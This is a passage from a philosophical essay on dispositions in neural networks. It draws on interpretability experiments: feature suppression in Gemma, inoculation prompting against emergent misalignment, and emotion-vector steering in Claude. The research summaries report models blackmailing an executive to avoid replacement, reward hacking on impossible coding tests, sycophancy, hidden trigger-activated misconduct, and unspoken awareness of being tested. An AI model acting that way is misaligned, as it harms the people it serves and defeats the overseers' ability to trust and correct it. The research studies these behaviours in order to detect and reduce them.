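where b is a constant, d₁ is the direction of the first feature and a₁(h) is how active that feature is. Most of the a's are zero for any given h. An experimenter can suppress a feature by subtracting its term from the activations and letting the model continue from there.

The team suppressed a feature specific to French and then tested how well Gemma 3 could write, understand and translate the language. The model stopped writing French, but its comprehension remained intact, as did its performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The team concludes that understanding French and tending to write it depend on separate mechanisms, and that suppressing a feature changes a model's output without removing its knowledge.

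Experiments on earlier Gemma models also found that a few features have a large effect on language. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) shifted the language of a model's output with up to 90% success by changing a single feature at one layer. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) suppressed the two features most specific to a language, which made models much worse at predicting text in that language but had far less effect on other languages. Suppressing several French features together did more damage to French than their separate effects would suggest. The paper describes the result as the loss of a specific language capability.

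A model can get worse at predicting French words and still know French. Suppose a prompt asks for the French word for "dog", and a model gives *chien* a probability of 90%, *chat* (cat) 0.9%, and various English words the remaining 9.1%. If someone then subtracts 10 from the score of every French word, the probability of *chien* falls to about 1 in 2,200, and the model's error on the right answer rises from 0.1 to 7.7 nats. But *chien* is still a hundred times as likely as *chat*, and a model that had never learned French would not be expected to favour *chien*.

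If suppressing Gemma's feature works like this, its knowledge of French vocabulary is still present in its input-output function, which includes the probabilities of words that users almost never see. The real intervention acts earlier in the calculation, so its effect may be less tidy. The autoencoder also reconstructs the activations imperfectly, and changing its features can't affect whatever it misses. So Gemma may understand French through other features or through something the autoencoder missed.

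### Packed glasses and antidotes

Gemma may have lost its disposition to write French, or the disposition may only be masked. Which is true depends partly on what we count as Gemma. Turyn, in *On dispositional masks*, distinguishes a glass in bubble wrap from the larger object made up of the glass and the wrap. The wrap masks the glass's disposition to break, but the larger object has no such disposition. Similarly, the network still has a disposition to write French, which the experimenter's subtraction masks, but the network and the subtraction together have no such disposition. A reductionist can accept this, because the network alone and the combined system have different input-output functions.

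Like the sorcerer's glass, the packed glass is a counterexample to the simple conditional analysis, because it is fragile but would not break if struck. Another counterexample, which *Teleological Dispositions* credits to the philosopher Alexander Bird, is a poison taken with its antidote. The poison is disposed to kill anyone who swallows it, but a person who also takes the antidote will survive. The antidote interrupts the process by which the poison kills and leaves the poison itself unchanged, whereas the sorcerer changes the glass.

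Lewis designed his 1997 repair for cases like the sorcerer's. On his *reformed analysis*, a thing is disposed to do R when S happens exactly if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if S happened and the thing kept B for long enough, S and B would together cause it to do R. An intrinsic property belongs to the thing itself and not to its surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this analysis to a live wire attached to a device that makes the wire dead whenever a conductor touches it. The wire would not conduct electricity if touched, so the simple analysis wrongly implies that it is dead. But the wire has free electrons and would conduct if it kept them, so the reformed analysis correctly counts it as live.

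The repair does not help with the packed glass, which would keep its molecular bonds throughout the blow and still not break. Lewis answers that we have described the stimulus too loosely. For example, he says a poison is something that kills "if ingested without its antidote". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is in tension with his argument about the sorcerer, which assumed that exact duplicates have the same dispositions. An unpacked duplicate of the packed glass is clearly disposed to break when struck, so the packed one should be too.

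Turyn adds that infinitely many things could protect a glass, so nobody could list them all as exceptions. If the laws of nature leave the outcome partly to chance, even a complete list would not guarantee that the glass breaks. Busck Gundersen (2017) examines several ways to defend the reformed analysis against masks and concludes that none saves it, because some fail and the others threaten to make Lewis's changes unnecessary.

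### Can a mask be part of what it masks?

The mask in the French experiment was outside the network, but an engineer could build it in by adding a hidden unit that computes how active the French feature is and subtracts the feature's term from the activations. The edited network would give the same outputs as Gemma with the external mask, but the suppression would be part of its weights.

The new unit cancels the effect of the weights that Gemma used to write French without removing or altering them, so it is not a fink. Philosophers disagree about whether such a unit could mask a disposition to write French or would mean that the network no longer had one.

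Sungho Choi holds that a thing's own intrinsic properties can't mask or fink its dispositions. Handfield defends a similar view in *Unfinkable dispositions*. In his version of the sorcerer story, the sorcerer enchants the glass in advance instead of waiting for someone to strike it, so the glass now has an intrinsic property that will turn it rubbery when struck. Handfield doubts that this glass is fragile. Similarly, a soldier without armour is no longer vulnerable after taking a hormone that would heal any wound almost immediately. Handfield argues that when we attribute a disposition to something, we are talking about its whole intrinsic state. Adding an interfering part therefore changes the basis of the disposition, and the thing loses that disposition.

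Shape, by contrast, doesn't depend on what would happen if someone checked it. Choi imagines a triangle that would turn into a rectangle if anyone started to count its corners, but it is still a triangle now.

Choi suggests two tests for whether something has a disposition. The first is whether it would respond in the right way, and the second is whether some duplicate of it, under the same laws of nature, clearly has the disposition. The packed glass fails the first test but passes the second, because an unpacked duplicate is clearly fragile. The enchanted glass fails both, since any duplicate would be enchanted too. The edited network also fails both, because it would not write French if asked, and every exact copy would contain the suppressing unit.

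In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird apply this reasoning to the puzzle of what makes it true that a person is following one rule and not another. People who can add still make mistakes, so we can't simply say they are disposed to always give the right sum. One proposal is that they have this disposition but their other dispositions sometimes mask it. Handfield and Bird reject this proposal because some of the interfering dispositions are fairly permanent and intrinsic to the person. The suppressing unit is likewise permanent and intrinsic to the edited network.

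Randolph Clarke thinks that intrinsic finks and masks are possible. He imagines a strong man who acquires an intrinsic property that saps his strength whenever he touches a heavy object. The man remains strong until he touches one, so his strength has an intrinsic fink. Clarke's example of an intrinsic mask comes from a childhood game of American football, in which he broke clear of the defenders, ran for the goal and dropped the ball. He had a disposition to take the ball all the way, but his disposition to drop it stopped him. *Superficial dispositionalism* (2010) also argues that anyone who accepts finks and masks should accept intrinsic ones.

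Choi replies that Clarke's reasoning attributes absurd dispositions to things. Aluminium has the kind of structure that disposes metals to rust, but a layer of oxide protects it. Clarke's reasoning seems to imply that aluminium is disposed to rust and that the oxide masks this disposition. It also seems to imply that a healthy bird is disposed to fall out of the sky and that its ability to fly masks this.

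Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, tries to separate plausible cases of opposing dispositions from absurd ones. Dispositions depend on circumstances, so a metal rod may be disposed to break when dropped near absolute zero but not in a kitchen. They also vary in strength. A soluble substance almost always dissolves in water, but a man might count as irascible if provocation makes him angry half the time. Kittle suggests that it is absurd to attribute two opposing dispositions to something if both are strong and the circumstances of one are the same as, or include, those of the other. A bird that is strongly disposed to fly can't also be strongly disposed to fall in the same conditions. But a boy who scores on 30% of his runs and drops the ball on 20% could be disposed to do both.

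### What the two sides say about the edited network

On the view that Choi, Handfield and Bird share, the edited network is not disposed to write French, but the original Gemma still is, even while an experimenter suppresses its feature from outside. A reductionist will agree, but he argues from the two networks' input-output functions, while Handfield argues from a thing's whole intrinsic state.

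Clarke's example of the strong man supports the opposite answer. The edited network still has the weights that Gemma used to write French, just as the man still has his muscles, so we might say it has kept the disposition. The uneasy engineer wants to say the same about the tax model, but then she faces a version of Choi's objection about birds. In the refusal experiments in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, removing one direction from a model's activations stopped nearly all its refusals of harmful requests. If an intact mechanism behind a mask is enough for a disposition, those models were disposed to comply all along. Some safety researchers might accept that, but it would make "disposed to help criminals" true of many models that reliably refuse.

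Kittle's criterion supports the engineer less than Clarke's example does. If the edited network never writes French in ordinary conversations, it is as strongly disposed as possible not to write French in those circumstances, so it cannot also be disposed to write it in them. If the suppression failed one time in ten, the network could have a weak disposition to write French. Choi would say it has a disposition to write French with a probability of 0.1, without positing a mask. The reductionist can accept either description, because both depend on the same output probabilities.

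The engineer could also specify different circumstances. Kittle says that a bird not disposed to fall in ordinary air may be disposed to fall in a vacuum. Similarly, the edited network is disposed to write French if someone removes the suppressing unit. But the reductionist does not count what would happen after a change inside the network.

Lewis's reformed analysis would count a network as disposed to write French even if it erased its French-writing weights whenever someone asked it for French, because it would write French if it kept those weights. The edited network keeps its French-writing weights, but the analysis says that it lacks the disposition, because the weights and a request for French would not together cause it to write any. It is hard to believe that a network that destroys its French has the disposition while one that merely holds it back does not, which suggests that the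 reformed analysis can't settle the dispute about masks inside a network.

### Comprehension is also output

A reductionist can reply that nothing in the French study requires a disposition beyond the model's outputs. We know that Gemma still understands French because of what it outputs when it receives French text. A model that had never learned the language would give worse answers, so the two models differ in behaviour. Suppressing the feature changed one part of Gemma's input-output function and left another mostly unchanged.

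This reply is right about what the study measured, but it does not explain why one small change stopped the model from writing French but not from understanding it. A functionalist can begin to explain this by saying that the feature has a causal role in choosing the output language but is not needed for reading French. That role does not settle whether the feature also *represents* French, since a causal role is only one of the usual criteria for a representation.

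Comprehension also doesn't prove that the model still has the means of writing French, since many people can follow a language they can't speak. In this case we know the means survived, because the weights did not change and the experimenter can stop subtracting the feature. A company that trained a model to stop writing French would not know in advance whether they had survived. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) argues that output tests can't show whether such training has deleted a feature or only suppressed it. It proposes trying to restore the feature in the model's activations, without retraining. A reductionist can agree that the result would be useful to know, but would call it a fact about how the model could recover a disposition.

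### Misconduct behind a prompt

Hiding a bad habit is more serious than hiding French. Fine-tuning a model on bad advice about one subject can make it misbehave on many others, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. One remedy is *inoculation prompting*, in which the company trains the model with a system prompt that describes it as malicious, then leaves the prompt out when people use the model. The model may then learn to give bad answers when the prompt calls for them, without becoming bad in general. Or it may become just as bad as it would have without the prompt, but learn to show it only when the prompt is present.

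An experiment posted on an online forum in 2026 aimed to distinguish between these possibilities. The experimenter fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on bad medical advice with different system prompts, then asked them questions unrelated to medicine. One copy's prompt described it as a malicious, evil assistant. Another's contained irrelevant facts, such as that Iceland has no mosquitoes. The first column of results comes from 41 questions and the other two from a separate set of eight.

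| System prompt in training | Misaligned answers with no prompt | With the training prompt restored | Original model with that prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | – | – |
| Malicious assistant | 3.6% | 36.8% | 39.7% |
| Irrelevant facts | 14.3% | 22.6% | 0.2% |

This copy's 36.8% rate of misconduct was about the same as the original model's on the same prompt, so the result gives no behavioural evidence that the training left broad misconduct hidden in the copy.

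The copy trained with irrelevant facts clearly behaves differently from the original model. On the eight questions, the sentence about mosquitoes raised the copy's rate of misaligned answers from 0.4% to 22.6% but hardly changed the original model's rate. Five other factual statements, none of which had appeared in training, raised the copy's rate to between 17% and 25%, while the original model gave no misaligned answers with any of them. An instruction to use complete sentences had no such effect, so the trigger may be any statement of fact. The reductionist can treat this copy like a sleeper agent with an unusually broad trigger.

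The experimenter also looked for evidence inside the models, and found the direction in which the misaligned copy's average activations differed from the original model's. Removing this direction cut the misaligned copy's bad answers from 24.9% to 3.9%, while removing a random direction of the same size cut them only to 21.1%. With no system prompt, the inoculated copies were no further along this direction than a copy trained on *correct* medical advice. Restoring their training prompts moved them about halfway from that copy's position to the misaligned copy's, whether the prompt was about malice or mosquitoes.

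For the copy trained to see itself as malicious, these activations are the main evidence that broad misalignment remained. But training on correct medical advice had already moved a model 61% of the way from the original to the misaligned copy, so much of the direction may reflect medical training rather than malice. The measurements also changed when the prompt changed, so they show how the model responds internally to a different input, not that it was secretly malicious while giving good answers.

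The experimenter also tested the medical advice itself, scoring from 0 to 1 how closely answers to new medical questions resembled the bad advice from training. The copy trained with the malicious prompt scored 0.048 without the prompt and 0.787 with it, slightly above the 0.765 of the copy trained with no prompt. This suggests that it had learned the bad advice but gave it only when given the malicious prompt. But the original model might also give bad medical advice if told to be malicious, so this result, like the others, needs to be compared with the original model's answers under that prompt.

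### Restoring a helpful assistant

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) examines a case where the suppressed tendency is good. The researchers studied versions of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on bad advice. They used a sparse autoencoder with two million features to find the 1,000 whose activity had fallen most during that training. They then added each feature's direction back to the activations at every token to see whether good behaviour would return.

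Several features restored alignment, and the one whose activity had fallen most worked best. Adding this feature, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" feature, brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in all the misaligned models. In normal conversations, it is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. The web pages that activate it most are explanations and instructions.

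Many of the features that restored good behaviour caused only limited misbehaviour when the researchers suppressed them in the original model. Features linked to misaligned personas, by contrast, could push a model towards either good or bad behaviour. The researchers infer that the persona features drive misalignment and that the helpful features protect against it. On this view, suppressing the helpful features does little in the original model because there is no misalignment for them to counteract.

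The evidence that something of the helpful assistant remained is internal, because the researchers changed the models' activations rather than the prompt. On Clarke's view, the misaligned models might still have had a masked disposition to help. Choi would say they had lost that disposition and that the intervention produced a system with different dispositions.

The result is also weaker evidence that a disposition survived than the return of Gemma's French when an experimenter stops suppressing it. Adding a direction supplies a missing signal, which may itself produce some of the helpful behaviour. OpenAI could test this by adding the same direction to the GPT-4o base model, which was never trained as an assistant. If that model became just as helpful, the misaligned models could have kept nothing from their assistant training.

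## Changing emotion representations inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

OpenAI restored good behaviour in its misaligned models by adding a single direction to their activations. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used a similar technique in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They found directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations that correspond to concepts such as desperation and calm. Strengthening or weakening these directions changed how often the model cheated, blackmailed and flattered. If one internal state affects so many kinds of conduct, an engineer might call it a disposition inside the network.

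### Finding a direction for desperation

The researchers started with 171 words for emotions. For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories, twelve on each of 100 topics, about a character who felt that emotion. The stories had to convey the emotion without using the word or a direct synonym. In one, a desperate character checks his bank balance every hour for two days.

The team then recorded the model's activations as it processed the stories. If m_e is the average activation for emotion e and m is the average over all the emotions, the direction for e is

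v_e = m_e − m.

The team also removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral conversations. The result is an *emotion vector*.

Stories about desperate people often mention debts and deadlines, so a vector might respond to these subjects rather than to desperation. To check for this kind of problem, the team changed single details in a prompt. In one prompt, a user feels great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the team raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, although the user sounded just as cheerful.

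The vectors respond to whichever emotion matters for the next few words and do not seem to record a lasting mood. The model uses the same vectors for the user, the assistant and fictional characters. The team trained a separate classifier to look for a character's underlying emotional state. It did well on dialogues like its training data, but the ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content.

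### Desperation, calm and misconduct

The researchers *steered* the model by adding a multiple of an emotion vector to its activations while it ran. At a strength of 0.05, the added vector is 5% as long as a typical activation at the layer where it is added. A negative strength pushes the model away from the emotion.

In the blackmail test, the model plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads a company's email. Alex learns that another system is about to replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised tests so readily that it didn't blackmail anyone in this scenario.

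They also tested *reward hacking*, getting a good score without doing what the task was meant to require. They gave the model seven coding tasks whose tests no legitimate solution could pass. In one task, it had to add up lists faster than Python can. The numbers in every test list rose in equal steps, so the model could pass by using a formula that gives wrong totals for some other lists.

| Test and steering strength | No steering | More desperate | Less desperate | More calm | Less calm |
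|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, one scenario, 0.05 | 22% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Reward hacking, adding lists, 0.05 | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Reward hacking, all seven tasks, 0.1 | – | About 70% | About 5% | About 10% | About 65% |

General disruption of the model does not easily explain these results. If any disruption made the model reckless, pushing it away from desperation should also have increased misconduct, but it reduced misconduct instead. The reductions in blackmail are harder to interpret because both the happy and the sad vector produced them, so part of the effect might come from anything that interrupts the model's planning. Steering with random directions of the same length would help separate the effects of specific emotions from those of general disruption.

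A lower blackmail rate did not always mean better conduct. Under strong steering away from calm, the model often told the whole company about the affair, which is not blackmail because Kyle can no longer bargain for its silence. The angry vector increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025, but at higher strengths the model's responses became too angry to use the secret strategically.

The team tested whether the model would push back when users made unlikely claims. Strengthening the happy, loving or calm vector made it more sycophantic, while weakening any of them made it less sycophantic but harsher. One user believed their paintings predicted the future. Without steering, the model politely suggested coincidence and proposed a way to check. With the loving vector at a strength of 0.1, it told the user not to fear their gift.

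### One state behind many behaviours

The engineer can argue that the desperate vector does what a disposition should do, because it connects what would otherwise be separate facts about blackmail, coding tests and many other situations. The model is more likely to take drastic shortcuts when the vector is more active. Strengthening the calm vector reduces cheating and increases flattery, a connection that a developer who knew only about the cheating might not expect.

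The vectors also help predict behaviour. Across six versions of a blackmail prompt, each run fifty times, the desperate vector tended to be more active before the model began its reply on the versions that led to more blackmail. Six prompts are too few to establish a precise relationship, but an experiment on preferences offers stronger evidence.

In that experiment, the team asked the model to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have high ratings (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to have low ones (−0.74). The researchers then steered the model with each of 35 vectors while it processed half of the activities, leaving the other half as a control. The blissful vector raised the ratings of the steered activities by an average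 of 212 points, and the hostile vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity half the time, it would choose it about 77% of the time after the blissful change and 15% after the hostile one. Across the 35 vectors, those that correlated more positively with the original ratings also tended to raise ratings more when used for steering (r = 0.85).

Some of this effect may come from the model's confusion about what the activities are, which is not quite the same as coming to like them. The researchers used a steering strength of 0.5, ten times that in the blackmail scenario. When they asked the model to describe defrauding elderly people with blissful steering at that strength, it wrote about brightening someone's day and did not mention fraud.

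The colleague can accept all of this and still be a reductionist. With the weights fixed, the desperate vector is a step in computing the model's input-output function, and steering changes that function. The vector may explain why the model would cheat on a certain task, but the disposition to cheat may still be only the fact that it would.

Being desperate is also different from being disposed to cheat when desperate. The vector's activity rises and falls within a single reply, so it is more like a moment of fear than a timid character. The weights connect signs of failure to the vector, and the vector to drastic action, and these connections persist. They are therefore a better candidate for the basis of a disposition than the vector's activity at any moment. They would also provide the kind of common cause that Davies looked for in a speaker's tacit knowledge.

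The reductionist view does not explain why training on one subject changes behaviour on another, but a common cause could help to explain it. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Sonnet 4.5 with its base model and found that training it as an assistant had made vectors such as "brooding" and "reflective" more active just before a reply, and "playful" and "spiteful" less active. The changes on neutral questions closely resembled those on emotionally difficult ones (r = 0.90). Such a broad shift might change behaviour in situations the training never covered, though the team did not test whether this one did.

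### Four conditions for a representation

The vector must do more than correlate with desperate situations to count as a representation of desperation. The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed four conditions that an internal state should meet before we treat it as representing what a model believes. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Zare applies them to the emotion vectors, with mixed results.

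| Condition | What it requires of a belief | Zare's verdict on the emotion vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is usually correct on questions the model should get right | No direct equivalent |
| Coherence | The states fit together logically and survive rephrasing | Partly met |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading the state works across subjects | Not established |
| Use | The state helps to determine what the model outputs | Best supported, but only in a weak sense |

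Researchers usually look for beliefs with a *probe*, a small classifier that receives only a model's activations. For example, they might train it on the activations produced by true and false sentences, then test whether it can label new sentences. A good result on one set of sentences doesn't show that the probe detects truth. Levinstein and Herrmann found that an early truth probe, trained on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones. It had learned to detect something else that correlated with truth in the training sentences.

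The emotion vectors handle negation better. In the early layers, the model responds similarly to a user who feels an emotion and one who says they do not. By the late layers, its response to the second user has fallen almost to zero. Related emotions also have similar vectors. But emotions do not entail one another as beliefs do, so it is unclear what full coherence would require.

Zare may be slightly too strict about uniformity. The "desperate" vector came from short stories, but it also responded to failed coding tests, threatening office emails and a long programming session in which the model was using up its token budget. This is evidence that one vector works across subjects. However, the researchers found many of their examples in the transcripts where a vector was most active, which does not show how often it responds when it shouldn't.

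An emotion cannot be true or false, so Zare suggests that the nearest equivalent of accuracy is whether it is appropriate to the situation. The "terrified" vector's response to a dangerous dose seems appropriate. As for use, steering shows that the vectors affect outputs, but not that they coordinate attention, memory and readiness to act as emotions do in people.

### The case for starting with behaviour

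In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that checklists like this one cannot identify a mental state unless researchers also study behaviour across varied contexts. They worry mainly that different mental states can pass the same internal test.

They give the example of belief and *acceptance*, which means treating something as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A barrister may accept that a client is innocent while preparing a defence, but refuse to bet money on it. Acceptance affects what someone does, applies to many subjects and must be fairly consistent, so it could meet much the same conditions as belief. A probe that labels sentences as true or false would probably not distinguish the two.

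We normally distinguish belief from acceptance by changing the circumstances. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay fairly constant across settings, while acceptance also depends on what is at stake. If a model stops treating a claim as true when a mistake would have worse consequences, and the evidence has not changed, it may only have accepted the claim.

Researchers can also read their own concepts into a network. A network trained on moves in the board game Othello seemed to represent the state of the board, but probes gave very different results depending on whether researchers labelled squares as black and white or as "mine" and "yours". Similarly, a probe meant to detect truth might instead detect what experts widely believe.

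This objection also applies to the emotion study. The desperate vector makes the model more likely to write "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt". Perhaps it represents urgency, or pressure to reach a goal, and "desperate" is just the word the researchers used to find it. They could test this by giving the model a quiz with a very short time limit and nothing at stake, then a hopeless problem with no time limit. The vector should activate more strongly on the quiz if it represents urgency, and more strongly on the problem if it represents desperation.

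Even a detailed account of a mechanism can be interpreted in more than one way. A model writing a rhyming couplet had selected the couplet's last word, but a rival rhyme continued to influence the line. The philosopher Williams took this as evidence that the model's state lacked the commitment of a human intention. Friedman and Duede reply that people often choose a plan partly because it leaves a second one open, so the rival rhyme's influence does not show a lack of commitment.

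They want researchers to start from behaviour, as biologists did with weakly electric fish. These fish use electric fields to find objects in the dark, and change their signals when another fish interferes. Biologists had mapped this response in detail using signals that covered the whole fish. They then watched the fish hunt and learned that such broad signals come mainly from other fish, while prey produces narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

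For language models, Friedman and Duede propose varying the prompts, the tools a model can use, the earlier conversation, and the weights and system instructions. The emotion study includes some of this variation, since it covers office emails, code, preferences and conversations with deluded users.

Their argument gives the reductionist only limited support. It concerns how researchers should identify internal states, and someone who believes in inner dispositions can agree that behaviour is essential evidence for them. The comparisons they recommend also go beyond a single input-output function, because changing the weights produces a different network. Their point complements He and colleagues' result about how much it takes to establish a mechanism. Researchers may be unable to tell from outputs alone which mechanism a network has, and even once they know the mechanism, they may need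 more evidence to tell which mental state, if any, it amounts to.

### Belief as a surface pattern

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel goes further and denies that belief depends on inner architecture at all. He holds that believing something means fitting a certain pattern of dispositions well enough. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will go there for a beer, say it is there if asked, be surprised to find none, and conclude that a guest can have one. An alien that fitted the pattern would have the belief, whatever its internal structure.

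The pattern can also be incomplete. Schwitzgebel describes a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, but whose spontaneous judgements of her students show a consistent racial bias. He says there may be no simple answer to whether she believes what she argues. A similar case would be a tax model that condemned fraud in every discussion of ethics but hinted at it when users were short of money. Finding a state labelled "fraud is wrong" inside the model would not settle what it believed.

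This theory is about surfaces, but it differs from behaviourism because the pattern includes dispositions to have feelings and to draw conclusions silently. We cannot tell from the emotion study whether Claude has the dispositions that involve feelings, because Sofroniew and colleagues take no position on whether the model feels anything.

Simon Goldstein and Levinstein take a view between these two. They ask whether a language model has internal states that carry information about the world, and whether it has dispositions to act that connect with those states in the right way. They argue that several leading theories of representation support a yes to the first question, but they find the evidence on action less clear. Friedman and Duede point out that Goldstein and Levinstein think researchers' "perfect internal access" to these models can partly make up for limited behavioural evidence.

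That access is perfect only in the sense that anyone with the weights can read every number, and they still have to work out what the numbers mean. But the two-part test is useful for the emotion vectors, which respond to facts such as the size of a dose and also change what the model does. They do better on it than a truth direction that a probe can read but the model may never use. Even if the vectors passed both parts, the colleague could still say that the dispositions to act belong to the input-output function and that the representations explain those dispositions.

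### Recovering a model of the world from choices

Behaviour alone can reveal some of what an agent seems to have inside it. In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals, an observer can use its choices to reconstruct a model of its environment.

The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. The agent has at least two possible actions and can eventually get from any state to any other. The probability of each result depends only on the current state and the action, and never changes. For any goal made up of at most n smaller steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have.

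Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with probability p, and an observer who does not know p can only watch what the agent chooses. The observer sets a goal that the agent can meet in two ways. It can press a red button and then have the door open at most k times in a fixed number of pulls, or press a blue button and then have it open more than k times. When k is small, a capable agent presses blue, because the door will probably open more than k times. As the observer raises k, the agent eventually switches to red. The switch comes roughly where both results are equally likely, so dividing that k by the number of pulls gives an estimate of p. Writing p̂ for the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

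|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If p is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and 0.007 for goals of 10,001 steps. The method needs goals with several steps because an agent that cares only about the immediate result can choose perfectly while revealing almost nothing about the probabilities.

The theorem helps the reductionist because the input-output function of an agent this capable fixes its knowledge of how the world works to within a small error, even though such knowledge sounds like something inside the agent. Two such agents that make the same choices cannot have very different models of their environment, at least if "model" means what the observer can extract.

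But it is the observer who extracts p, and the same method would recover it from an enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and situation, since the table would produce the same choices. The table might have no state that represented the lever's reliability and affected all the choices that depended on it. The theorem therefore shows that behaviour can contain the *information* in a representation, but not that a separate internal state carries it or that such a state is nothing more than behaviour.

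The theorem also covers only the probabilities of events in the environment, not the agent's emotions or how it calculates. Its guarantee does not apply directly to language models, because they often work with partial information in a changing world and fail at many long tasks.

### Reading models in late 2026

Researchers can now read much more from a network's activations than the presence of one emotion. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both for accurate rebuilding. During Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say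 so.

The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. A description might sound plausible and still mislead, so the team checked its audit findings with other methods, including changes to the prompt. Friedman and Duede recommend something similar.

Such tools matter most when a model's written reasoning contains no warning. In the emotion study, the desperate vector could make the model cheat on the list-adding task while its reasoning showed no clear sign of desperation. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that use it to detect cheating as it happens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved method for reading the concepts a model uses mid-calculation, including intermediate reasoning steps.

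A complete explanation of a large model is still far off. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks, towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and use monitoring methods that inspect a model's activations directly.

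Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, according to Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Some researchers are more hopeful about the original aim. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most individual neurons are understandable, even in models with trillions of parameters. A better architecture raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in the last layer of an older image-recognition network from almost none to 99–100%, with no change in the network's size or training data. Even if researchers understood every neuron, they would still have to explain how the neurons together produce a model's behaviour.

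### A state that changes no output

Better tools might one day let the engineer translate a state inside the tax model as "this user should hide some income", even though the state never affects the advice, whatever the user types. Would she have found a disposition?

The answer depends on what "never affects" means. If it means only that another network could give the same outputs without the state, almost any internal state would count. A lookup table could in principle match Claude's outputs without a desperate vector, but the vector still affects Claude's outputs. Similarly, the scores in the harmless system that simulates Satan help select every reply, even though a saintly twin would select the same replies.

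A state that makes no difference within its own network is a stranger case. Let d(x) be the activity of a hidden unit that a probe can read perfectly, and let the network's output be

g(x) + w · d(x), with w = 0.

The unit may carry information about the input, but steering or removing it would not change the output for any input. So it fails Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use and the action part of Goldstein and Levinstein's test. Schwitzgebel would find no difference in what the network is disposed to say or do. Lewis's reformed analysis leads to the same conclusion, because the unit would not help cause any response. These philosophers disagree about what a belief or disposition is, but none of their accounts would make this unit a disposition to give bad advice.

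A functionalist could still care about the unit if it affected other internal states. Putnam's perfect actors feel pain without being disposed to show it. Similarly, a state might be part of a system's thoughts or feelings without affecting its outputs. It could then dispose the system to have certain thoughts without disposing it to recommend anything.

Further training could also make the unit affect the model's output. Similarly, the hand-built network always output 0, but it needed only a higher output weight to solve a new task. So the engineer would have a good reason to prefer a tax model without the unit, even if neither model would ever recommend fraud in its current form.
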